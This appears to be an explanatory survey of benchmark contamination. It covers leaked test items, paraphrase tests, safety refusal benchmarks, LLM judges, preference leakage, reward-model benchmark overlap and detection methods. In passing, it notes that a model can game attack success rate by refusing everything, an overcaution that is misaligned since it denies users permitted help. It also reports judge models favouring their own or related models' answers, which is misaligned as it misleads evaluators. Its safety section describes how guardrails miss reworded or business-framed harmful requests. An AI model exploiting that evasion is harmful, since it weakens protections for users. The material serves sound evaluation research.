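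Recall may also fail on some leaked questions but not others. If it failed on about 45% of them, the two errors would cancel out and ASR would be 25%, the same as without the leak. A plausible ASR is therefore not evidence that the test was clean.

Accuracy after the attack is more informative than either ratio when rewording a question stops the model from recalling the answer. It is 45% with or without the leak, because the model has to rely on its own ability in both cases. Reporting accuracy before and after the attack shows whether a high PDR comes from a low score after the attack or an unusually high one before it.

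Whether a model can still recall a leaked test item under attack probably depends on what the attack alters. Zhu and colleagues altered the task instruction but not the test item, so a leaked item would still appear word for word. The model should recall it more often than if the question had been reworded, so contamination would tend to lower PDR on their benchmark, though they didn't test this.

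### Planted leaks in models that read images

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) contaminated two vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, by fine-tuning them on the test questions of MMStar and RealWorldQA. Both benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions that require a model to look at an image. The researchers saved each model after one, two and three passes through the data.

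To make the altered test, they picked a different answer option for each question and had an image generator redraw the picture to make that option correct. For instance, one question asks for a road's speed limit, and the new picture shows the same road with a different number on the sign. They discarded pictures that didn't clearly support the new answer, which left about a third of MMStar.

The table shows results for one of their fine-tuning methods, with PDR calculated from the accuracies.

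| Model | Original MMStar | Altered MMStar | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | −83% |
| LLaVA, one pass | 52.5% | 44.2% | 16% |
| LLaVA, three passes | 54.3% | 38.2% | 30% |
| Qwen, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | −26% |
| Qwen, one pass | 78.4% | 71.3% | 9% |
| Qwen, three passes | 96.0% | 63.6% | 34% |

Every contaminated model did worse on the altered pictures, losing between 7 and 43 points across both fine-tuning methods. Greater difficulty can't explain the drop, because the clean models did better on the altered pictures, which often showed the relevant detail more clearly.

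Contamination also lowered accuracy on the altered pictures, where Qwen scored almost 15 points below the clean model after three passes. This resembles the fourth row of the running example, where the right answer has changed and the model still gives the old one. Repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset may also have damaged the models' general ability to read images. Separating the two causes would require a model fine-tuned on equally many questions from outside the test.

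The altered MMStar is easier than the original, so the PDRs in the table are a poor measure of robustness in ordinary use. Park and colleagues' experiment with NaturalBench is easier to interpret. The benchmark contains pairs of real photographs for which the same question has different answers. Clean LLaVA scored 65.6% on one half of the pairs and 65.9% on the other, so the halves were about equally hard. After three training passes through the first half, its accuracy rose to 98.6% on that half and fell to 53.1% on the second. Its PDR therefore rose from about zero to 46%.

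Those experiments used heavy contamination. Park and colleagues also tested a lighter case, in which they mixed RealWorldQA into a corpus of 665,000 training examples and trained LLaVA on it once. On the original questions, the contaminated model scored 51.8% and the clean model 52.1%. On the altered questions, they scored 50.0% and 56.4%. A robustness test might therefore reveal contamination that leaves the ordinary score unchanged. But the test had only 440 images, so a 6-point gap could be due to chance.

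Paraphrased questions also produced the effect. LLaVA versions trained on paraphrases of RealWorldQA questions lost 3 to 20 points on the altered test, while the clean model gained 4. The paraphrasing changed only the text, though, so the models could still have memorized the pictures.

*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) reports similar evidence from a small language model for programming, which was fine-tuned for 20 passes on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, and then tested on altered versions of the programs. The contaminated model scored lower on the altered programs than on the originals. For one type of alteration, the leak hardly affected the score on the altered programs, as in the running example where rewording breaks recall. The effect was more extreme for the small models trained on copies of MATH, whose scores fell to almost zero when the problems were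 reworded.

Fine-tuning can also produce gains that persist when the problems are reworded, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with MuSR reasoning problems. An attack that only changes the wording would probably not reveal such a leak, and the model's PDR might even fall.

### Rewording when nobody knows what leaked

Evaluators who have no uncontaminated version of a model often reword the test and treat a drop in accuracy as a sign of memorization. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) did this with ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each answered questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged.

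| Model answering | Questions | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

The PDRs range from about 7% to 12%. Rewording could have disrupted the models' recall of memorized questions, but poor paraphrases could also explain the drops. Navarro Carranza found that some paraphrases added or left out information, and didn't check whether either model had trained on ARC. Keeping the answer options unchanged could also have hidden some contamination, since Cao and colleagues showed that models can often pick the right option without being given the question. Rewording also changed some answers from wrong to right, though it changed more from right to wrong.

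*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in both directions on a larger scale. It tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with several paraphrases of each question. A language model and a second program checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of the pairs they reviewed, depending on the benchmark. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling couldn't explain the differences.

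Overall accuracy typically changed by less than 5 points, but many individual answers changed. GPT-4o solved 79.2% of the MATH-500 problems in their original wording and the same share by majority vote, which counts a problem as solved if the model usually gets it right across the different wordings. The two results disagreed on 9.7% of the problems. If these were all changes between right and wrong, about 5% of the problems went from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. The ASR would then be about 6%, even though the PDR is zero.

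Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorization alone can't explain how models respond to rewording, because a model that relied on memorized wording wouldn't do better when that wording changed. Some apparent signs of contamination may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

This is a good reason not to treat a drop as proof of a leak, but it doesn't rule leaks out. If the original wording were just one phrasing among many, about as many answers should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A leak should make changes from right to wrong more common. The net drop, which PDR measures, is therefore a better sign of contamination than ASR, which counts the right-to-wrong half of ordinary fluctuation as damage. But awkward paraphrases have the same effect as a leak, so even a net drop is ambiguous.

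The results on GSM8K suggest one way to tell these causes apart. GPT-4.1's average accuracy across the wordings was 4.3 points lower than on the original questions, but its majority-vote accuracy was only 0.4 points lower. If rewording had broken the model's recall of an item, accuracy should have fallen on most paraphrases of that item, and majority-vote accuracy should have fallen too. A few faulty or confusing paraphrases per question fit the result better. Navarro Carranza's test had only one paraphrase per question, so the drops on ARC can't be checked this way.

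Rewording doesn't always lower scores. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of modified olympiad problems, compares 12 models' scores on its original problems and on versions reworded by GPT-4o. The scores were nearly the same except for o1-mini's, which differed by 4.0 points, a gap that is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 12 comparisons. The developers had already modified the olympiad problems and expected little contamination, so this kind of comparison could serve as a baseline. If the same rewording method lowers a model's score by 1 point on a new test and 8 points on an old one of similar difficulty, a leak becomes a much more likely explanation.

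### Attack success rate in safety tests

In safety tests, ASR usually means the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), for example, uses a safety score of 1 − ASR, the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. The denominator is all the requests, rather than the answers that were correct before an attack. Many of these tests are refusal benchmarks, which *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes as harmful questions to which the only safe response is a refusal. (A judge usually decides whether the model complied, so the judge's errors affect ASR too.)

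Training can teach a model to refuse the particular prompts in these tests, even though there is no answer key to memorize because the correct response is always to refuse. If the model refuses every leaked prompt, and the leaked prompts are no different from the rest, leaking 30% of the test cuts ASR by 30%, just as it cut the miss rates in the fairness example. A model that complies with 40% of new harmful requests would have an ASR of 28%. If the whole test had leaked, its ASR would be zero. A leak could also raise ASR if the training text paired the prompts with replies that complied.

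If a model trained to refuse published prompts also learns to refuse similar requests it has never seen, its lower ASR reflects a real improvement in safety. But a model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so evaluators often test it on harmless requests as well.

Published prompts do end up in training data. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes building training data from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and using HarmBench to choose between model versions. This is a legitimate use of a validation set, and the paper discloses it, but the resulting model's attack success rate on HarmBench is no longer a fair estimate of how it handles new requests.

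Prompts can also leak because safety datasets borrow from one another. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, found 37 of the 440 basic prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, in its own training data. It removed them and their variants before scoring. Leaving them in could have changed the refusal rate by at most 8 points. A larger risk is that refusals may not carry over to new requests. The fine-tuned model refused only 17.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a different benchmark, while the model it started from refused 59.0%.

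### Published and new harmful requests

The direct test of how contamination affects attack success rate would be to give a model both published harmful requests and new ones that are otherwise alike. Most comparisons so far vary other factors besides whether the prompts are new.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that the median refusal rate on harmful test prompts fell from 94% to 65% after surface rewording, equivalent to a rise in ASR from 6% to 35%. Memorized wording could explain the rise, but so could refusal training that covered too narrow a range of phrasings, even if it included none of the test prompts.

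*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares a leaderboard based on fixed safety tests with newly generated prompts. Five models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Gemini 3, scored at least 93% on the leaderboard but refused less than 70% of the new prompts. The two numbers measure different things, because the leaderboard averages seven refusal tests with two content moderation tests. The smallest Gemma 3 model did about equally well on the leaderboard (93.3%) and the new prompts (93.8%), while the largest scored 92.2% and 85.5%. Leaked tests could produce this pattern if larger models memorize more, but larger models may also be more willing or able to answer unfamiliar requests.

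The largest gaps come from guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach a chat model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the figures were 56.2% and 49.7%.

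For some models, part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through scores much better on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, but the share of harmful prompts it caught did not clearly drop. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones.

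The mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result, since the same calculation gives about 90% for harmful public prompts and at most 36% for new ones. But the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones presented their requests as ordinary professional business. Young notes that this difference in style could explain the gap, so the gap doesn't prove contamination.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap for another detector of harmful prompts, which had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on a test it hadn't seen. The paper attributes this gap to memorization. But a detector that had learned anything general about harmful prompts should catch at least a few new ones, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the second test may have posed a different kind of problem.

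*StealthGraph* (2026) includes a comparison that keeps the style more constant. Its basic set contains newly generated requests as openly harmful as those in older benchmarks. Averaged over six models, ASR was 15.2% on the new requests and between 5.2% and 23.9% on three public sets. If the models had only memorized the public prompts, they should have complied with the new ones noticeably more often. The result suggests that refusals of openly harmful requests mostly carry over to new ones, and that differences in wording account for much of the gap in the other comparisons. ASR also varies more than fourfold among the public sets, so a gap between a public set and a new one can easily arise without any leak.

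## What happens when the judge has seen the test?

Contamination can reach a test through its judge, even if the tested model has never seen any of its items. The judge may have trained on the test questions or their reference answers, or it may be related to the model that generated the tested model's training data. The benchmark used to validate the judge's accuracy may also have leaked. Judges here include reward models, which score answers during another model's training, and learned metrics such as MetricX for translation.

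Researchers have directly measured how much a related judge changes a model's win rate. For the other two problems, they have mostly measured the judge's own accuracy, so we have to derive the effect on the tested model's score.

### From judge errors to scores

A judge that marks answers right or wrong makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks as correct. Together they determine the score:

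observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10. The observed score is 0.57 + 0.04 = 61%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the false positive rate rises to 0.25, the score becomes 0.57 + 0.10 = 67%, although the model's answers have not changed.

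The formula holds for any metric that counts a judge's verdicts, and the distortion is largest when the true rate is low. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, the same rise in false positives moves its measured attack success rate from 14% to 29%. In a fairness test, a judge that is more lenient towards answers about one group can create a false gap. If the true rate is 60% for both groups but the judge's false positive rate is 0.10 for one and 0.25 for the other, the observed gap is 6 points.

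A judge that is equally lenient towards every model shrinks the differences between their scores but keeps their order, as long as its sensitivity exceeds its false positive rate. The order can change when the judge favours one model. If the judge has a false positive rate of 0.25 for a model with a true rate of 60%, that model scores 67%. A better model, with a true rate of 65%, scores 65% if the judge's false positive rate for it is 0.10.

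### Judges trained on the test questions

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do better on questions from their own training data. They fine-tuned three models as judges, using DeepScaleR (40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU). For each question, the judge sees two responses from the same model, one right and one wrong, and must pick the right one. It gets credit only if it picks correctly with the responses shown in both orders, so a judge that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average.

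They then tested the judges on new responses to the training questions and on responses to questions held out of training. This table shows DeepScaleR results for one training method, with responses from stronger models.

| Judge | Before fine-tuning: training questions | Before: held-out questions | After fine-tuning: training questions | After: held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4% | 27.8% | 65.2% | 59.3% |
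| Ministral 8B | 28.7% | 29.1% | 67.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 37.7% | 38.0% | 81.3% | 71.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the judges did about equally well on both groups of questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gaps that appeared afterwards. Across judges, training methods and sources of responses, accuracy on DeepScaleR was 2 to 10 points lower on the held-out questions in 17 of 18 comparisons and slightly higher in the other. On MMLU-Pro, it was 1 to 5 points lower in all 12.

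The responses were new, so the judges could not have memorized the verdicts. They may have learned the right answer to each question from the correct responses in training and then compared the new responses with it, though the experiment did not test this.

This kind of exposure makes a judge more accurate on the leaked test, which should bring its scores closer to the truth. The harm comes when an evaluator relies on that measured accuracy and uses the judge on new questions. Exposure could also make verdicts worse if the judge has learned a faulty reference answer or rejects good answers that differ from the one it knows. DeepScaleR and MMLU-Pro have a single checkable answer per question, so they are poor tests of that risk.

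A judge can also go out of date without any leak. Judges trained on responses from weaker, mostly older models lost 1 to 6 points on responses from stronger ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalize, but the same judges already did 3 to 5 points worse on the stronger models' responses before fine-tuning, so those models' mistakes were probably harder to spot. Retraining on the stronger models' responses did improve the judges by up to 7.6 points.

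It is harder to establish whether the judges in use have seen the tests they grade. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's secondary-school exam and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a corpus that has been public since 2012. To look for memorization, Sunkavalli gave 11 of the models the first 150 words of an essay and compared their continuations with the real text. The threshold for flagging a model was an overlap three standard deviations above its overlap on synthetic essays generated after its training. None of the 22 combinations of judge and corpus exceeded it.

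Sunkavalli calls this test a weak detector and claims only that it found no verbatim recall. The twelfth judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before it could be tested. The test also measured only whether the models could reproduce the essays, although a grader would gain most from knowing the grades that people had given those essays.

The audit found much larger problems unrelated to leaks. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on the same Portuguese essays, although all 12 judges correlated about equally well with the human grades. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average grade by 133 points. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. A modest effect of contamination would be hard to notice among differences this large.

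### Preference leakage

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on responses written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a related model then judges the student, it may reward habits the student copied from the stronger model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this bias, which can occur even if no test items leak.

They distinguish three ways in which the judge and the writer of the training data can be related:

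- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B and one copy of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of responses. They started from base models so that these students would not already have learned from another model's responses. The students then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). The three large models judged which of two students had answered better.

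The preference leakage score compares two students, each of which has its own related judge. For each student,

excess = (win rate from its own judge − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

and the score is the average of the two students' excesses. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student only 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, so the excess is 9.15 / 45.95 = 19.9%. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time with its own judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, for an excess of 16.9%. The preference leakage score is therefore 18.4%.

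When two students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score roughly equals the difference between the win rates the two judges give the same student, here 18.3 points. If the true win rate is halfway between those two figures, each judge inflates its own student's win rate by about 9 points. But the score would be the same if one judge were right and the other were off by the full 18 points.

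| Student | Judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% |

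All of the large scores involve Gemini. On 100 questions that people also judged, Gemini showed the strongest bias towards its own students and Llama the weakest. A later test added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth judge, and Claude's average scores ranged from −3.5% with Llama to 14.8% with Gemini. A score near zero doesn't rule out bias. If GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, each may favour the other's student as much as its own, and the formula would not detect this bias.

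The exact sizes are uncertain. Resampling the Arena-Hard questions showed that the scores involving Gemini were unlikely to be due to chance. But rewording the judges' instructions raised one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

The remaining experiments mostly used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, whose average score over the two benchmarks was 23.6%. To find out how much synthetic data it takes to produce the bias, Li and colleagues replaced part of the training data with responses written by humans or by a mixture of other models. The score rose as they increased the judge's share of the data from 10% upwards, and they found no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared. In this respect, the share of synthetic data acts like the dose in ordinary contamination.

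The bias also weakened as the relationship grew more distant. When the training data came from a Mistral model that had learned from the judge, the average score was still 19% to 22%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the models that wrote the data, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when they were older relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The bias also depended on how the student learned. Training it on pairs of responses that the large models had ranked, instead of on responses they had written, produced an average score of 5.2%. Putting a few of their responses in the prompt, without any training, produced no bias towards the judge's own student.

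Ordinary test-set contamination tends to affect larger models more because they memorize more, but preference leakage was somewhat stronger in small student models. The average leakage score was 35.4% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 27.9% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model learns mainly the surface features of its teacher's output.

Other results also suggest that the bias works through surface habits. The judges recognized their own students' answers little better than chance, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was also weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems, where a judge has less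 room to reward style.

Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 as its judge and lists models trained on the output of GPT models, including three versions of Vicuna. It ranked the three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, a leaderboard based on human votes, did. A difference of about one place for three models could easily have a cause other than their training on GPT output.

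Li and colleagues tested five remedies on pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer in each pair came from a student model trained on GPT-4's output. They calculated how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer, out of the pairs where it could make that mistake, and subtracted the equivalent rate for the other answer.

| Remedy | Remaining bias, in points |
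|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against the bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One overall correction | 20.7 |
| Correction based on similar comparisons | 7.3 |

The only remedy that clearly worked was to estimate the judge's bias from similar comparisons in a held-out set and adjust the verdict to correct for it. General paraphrasing did not help, perhaps because it kept much of the distinctive style. An evaluator who doesn't know which models trained on which data can still avoid the worst cases by using judges from several model families and checking whether the ranking depends on the judge.

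### Self-preference with a control group

Earlier studies reported that judges prefer their own answers, a bias known as self-preference. These studies looked at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than its rival's and counted how often the judge still voted for its own. But a model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this explains most of the reported effect.

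Their control is to replace the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and have the judge compare it with the same rival. Then

self-preference = probability of a vote for its own inferior answer − probability of a vote for the other model's inferior answer

On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 52.8%. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42.5%, so self-preference accounts for only 10.3 points.

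Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier examples stayed statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior news summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. Some strong effects remained, especially in larger models. Llama 3.3 70B still had a self-preference of 23.3 points on MMLU, down from a raw 65.4%.

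The control may remove some real bias along with the noise, because some of the replacement answers came from models in the judge's family, and a judge that favours its whole family would favour those too. For open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was better. Some of the mathematics results rest on fewer than 30 questions.

The criticism applies less to preference leakage, because both judges there compare the same pairs of answers. If neither judge can tell which answer is better and both vote at random, each student gets a win rate of 50% and the preference leakage score is zero. But the score has no baseline for how much two judges disagree about students related to neither of them. Adding such students to the experiment would show how much of an 18-point disagreement is ordinary.

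### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge and a model can also be related in undocumented ways, such as by training on the same web pages. If both learned the same wrong answer, the judge will probably mark it correct, which raises the false positive rate for that model. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for such relationships among 18 models by studying their errors. Shared correct answers are weak evidence of a relationship, since good models agree on those anyway.

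One of their measures is how much more often two models fail the same question than its difficulty predicts. If each model fails 10% of the questions at a given difficulty, both should fail the same one about 1% of the time. A joint failure rate of 4% would be an excess of 3 percentage points. Easy questions get more weight because failing one together is more surprising. A second measure is how often two models pick the same wrong option, adjusted for how often other models pick it.

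Kuai and colleagues computed both measures on 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro. They then had GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B judge answers to 1,000 law and business questions. A larger share of the answers that judges endorsed were wrong when the answering model's errors resembled the judge's own. The correlations for the two measures were 0.508 and 0.520, and on MATH-500 they were 0.441 and 0.457.

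Part of this correlation could arise without biased judges. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10, about 97% of the answers it endorses are correct for a model with 80% accuracy, but only 93% for a model with 60% accuracy. Weaker models therefore look over-endorsed even if the judge treats all models alike. They also fail more questions, which leaves more room for shared failures. Comparing false positive rates, which don't depend on the model's accuracy in this way, would be more convincing.

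The audit identifies dependence between models but not its cause, so it can't show that contamination was responsible. Its practical benefit was also small. A majority vote of three judges gave the right verdict 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised this to 88.1%, and then giving less weight to dependent judges raised it to 88.2%.

### Systems that contain their own judge

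The relationship is closest when developers build the judge into the system it grades. For instance, a search engine can have a language model rate each document's relevance and put the best-rated ones at the top. If the same model then evaluates the results, the system has already used the judgments it is graded against.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with 60 leading entries to a 2024 competition for retrieval systems. UMBRELA, a judge based on a language model, reordered each system's results and then scored them. The metric, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are ranked first. The reordered systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human relevance ratings, while UMBRELA's own ratings gave inflated scores. UMBRELA and the human raters no longer agreed on which of the top systems were better. One real entry that already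 contained a language-model judge scored 0.81 with the automatic ratings and 0.63 with the human ones.

Dietz's essay *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* stresses that building a judge into a system often improves it, including in the opinion of human raters. Problems arise when many developers do this. An evaluator first checks the judge against human ratings of existing systems and finds that they agree. Developers then use the judge's ratings as a component, and the leaderboard fills with systems that share its errors. The original check no longer applies to these systems, but the scores don't show that. In an extreme case, an evaluator could define the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, and BM25 would get a perfect score.

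According to the essay, using several judges, hiding the labels or varying the judge's prompt doesn't solve the problem, because developers can build anything the evaluator uses into their systems too. Its remedy is to collect new human ratings of the current systems in every round, since a system can train on old human ratings as easily as on a model's.

Outside research, parts of the Bing search engine already retrain on labels from language models, according to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025). *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) proposes small judges, each trained for a single search topic, and warns against using them inside a retrieval system because this "constitutes training on the test set".

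### RewardBench and the Skywork data

Evaluators choose judges partly by their scores on benchmarks for judges, which can leak into training data like any other benchmark. *RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on prompts with one better and one worse answer. A model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing yields 50%.

Several of the top reward models on RewardBench had trained on a collection of 80,000 preference pairs from the developer Skywork. Nathan Lambert (natolambert) reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that this collection overlapped with the benchmark. His counts add up to 673 RewardBench prompts that shared a run of at least seven words with a training prompt, including 233 in mathematics and 297 in programming. Some of these matches are probably coincidental, since short matches can be stock phrases,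 but others were clearly the same prompt, such as a request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

The overlapping prompts came from a dataset made with Magpie, a method that gives a chat model an empty conversation and lets it write the user's question. Llama 3.1 405B wrote these prompts, and Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained it on some of the same prompts that RewardBench used. If so, Llama reproduced test prompts from its own training data, and they were then used to train another model, whose developer had no obvious reason to suspect a leak.

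Lambert published a cleaned version of the collection and added a warning to the leaderboard for models known to have been trained on the original. Zhilin Wang (2025) recounts in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that Skywork also released a second version without the overlapping examples.

Lambert's search compared only the prompts, so it shows that the questions leaked but not that the better and worse answers did. A leak of questions alone resembles the experiment by Singh, Xu and colleagues, in which judges saw new responses to familiar questions and gained up to 10 points. Those judges trained on every question several times, so the gain for the Skywork models may have been much smaller.

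*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used mostly unpublished prompts from real users, and models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. The new test is also harder, so the drop is weaker evidence of inflated old scores than it is sometimes taken to be. It usually offers one good answer and three bad ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%, and it adds difficult areas such as following precise instructions, where most of the top models scored below 50%.

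As a rough calculation, suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers 95% of the time. If it reliably picks the right answer on 90% of the items and guesses on the rest, it would score 92.5% with four answers. If it instead has an independent 5% chance of ranking each bad answer above the good one, it would score about 86%. Going from two answers to four could therefore account for about 2.5 to 9 of the 20 points by itself.

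Removing the overlapping examples from the Skywork data had little effect on how well the models judged new prompts. On the new benchmark, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 75.8% with the original data and 75.3% with the cleaned data, and its 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.1% and 71.7%. With either version of the data, the models still scored much lower on the new benchmark than on the earlier one, as did reward models from other developers.

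Wang found stronger signs of overfitting in a later Skywork model, which was trained on 40 million unreleased preference pairs. JudgeBench, another test for judges, includes 154 knowledge questions that require the answer letter to be written five times in a row, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the responses. This should not change which response is right.

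| Skywork reward model | Original questions | Without the repeated letters | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 2, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 2 | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, version 2 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

After the change, the model trained on 40 million pairs got about 21 fewer questions right, and the others got 7 to 9 fewer. The 40-million-pair model also lost its lead over the otherwise similar Llama model trained on less data. Wang regards this as a sign of overfitting to the JudgeBench format, which a leak could have caused, but not as proof of a leak. That is a fair reading, since the test had only 154 questions and a single alteration.

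An inflated certificate matters most to an evaluator who tries to correct for the judge's errors. Solving the judge-error formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a judge's false positive rate is 0.10 on a leaked benchmark but 0.25 on new answers, and its true positive rate is 0.95 on both. A model with a true score of 60% on new answers then has an observed score of 67%. If the evaluator corrects this score using the benchmark's false positive rate, the result is (0.67 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), which is also 67%. The score is still seven points too high, but it now appears to have been corrected.

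## Can contamination be detected and its effect on scores removed?

Evaluators can often detect heavy contamination from a model's behaviour, but they miss most light contamination, and no existing test can prove that a model has never seen a benchmark. Correcting a score is harder because it requires estimating what the model would have answered without the leak. A method published in 2026 does this fairly well in simulation when leaked items appeared many times in the training data, but the developer has to prepare for it before training.

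### Confidence in the original and in a paraphrase

If training on a question makes a model surer of its answer, its confidence should drop when someone rewords the question. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, turned this idea into a significance test. A language model first rewords every question in the benchmark. The model under test answers both versions, and the evaluator asks it whether each answer is correct. The probability it assigns to "Yes" counts as its confidence. A paired t-test then checks whether confidence is higher on the originals:

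t = average difference in confidence / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of questions)

A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of contamination.

To validate the test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on questions from WMDP, a set about biology, chemistry and computer security that was released after both models. The p-values were 0.00000006 and 0.0002 on the questions used for training, and 0.92 and 0.75 on the others. The test detected no contamination in the original models on either group of questions.

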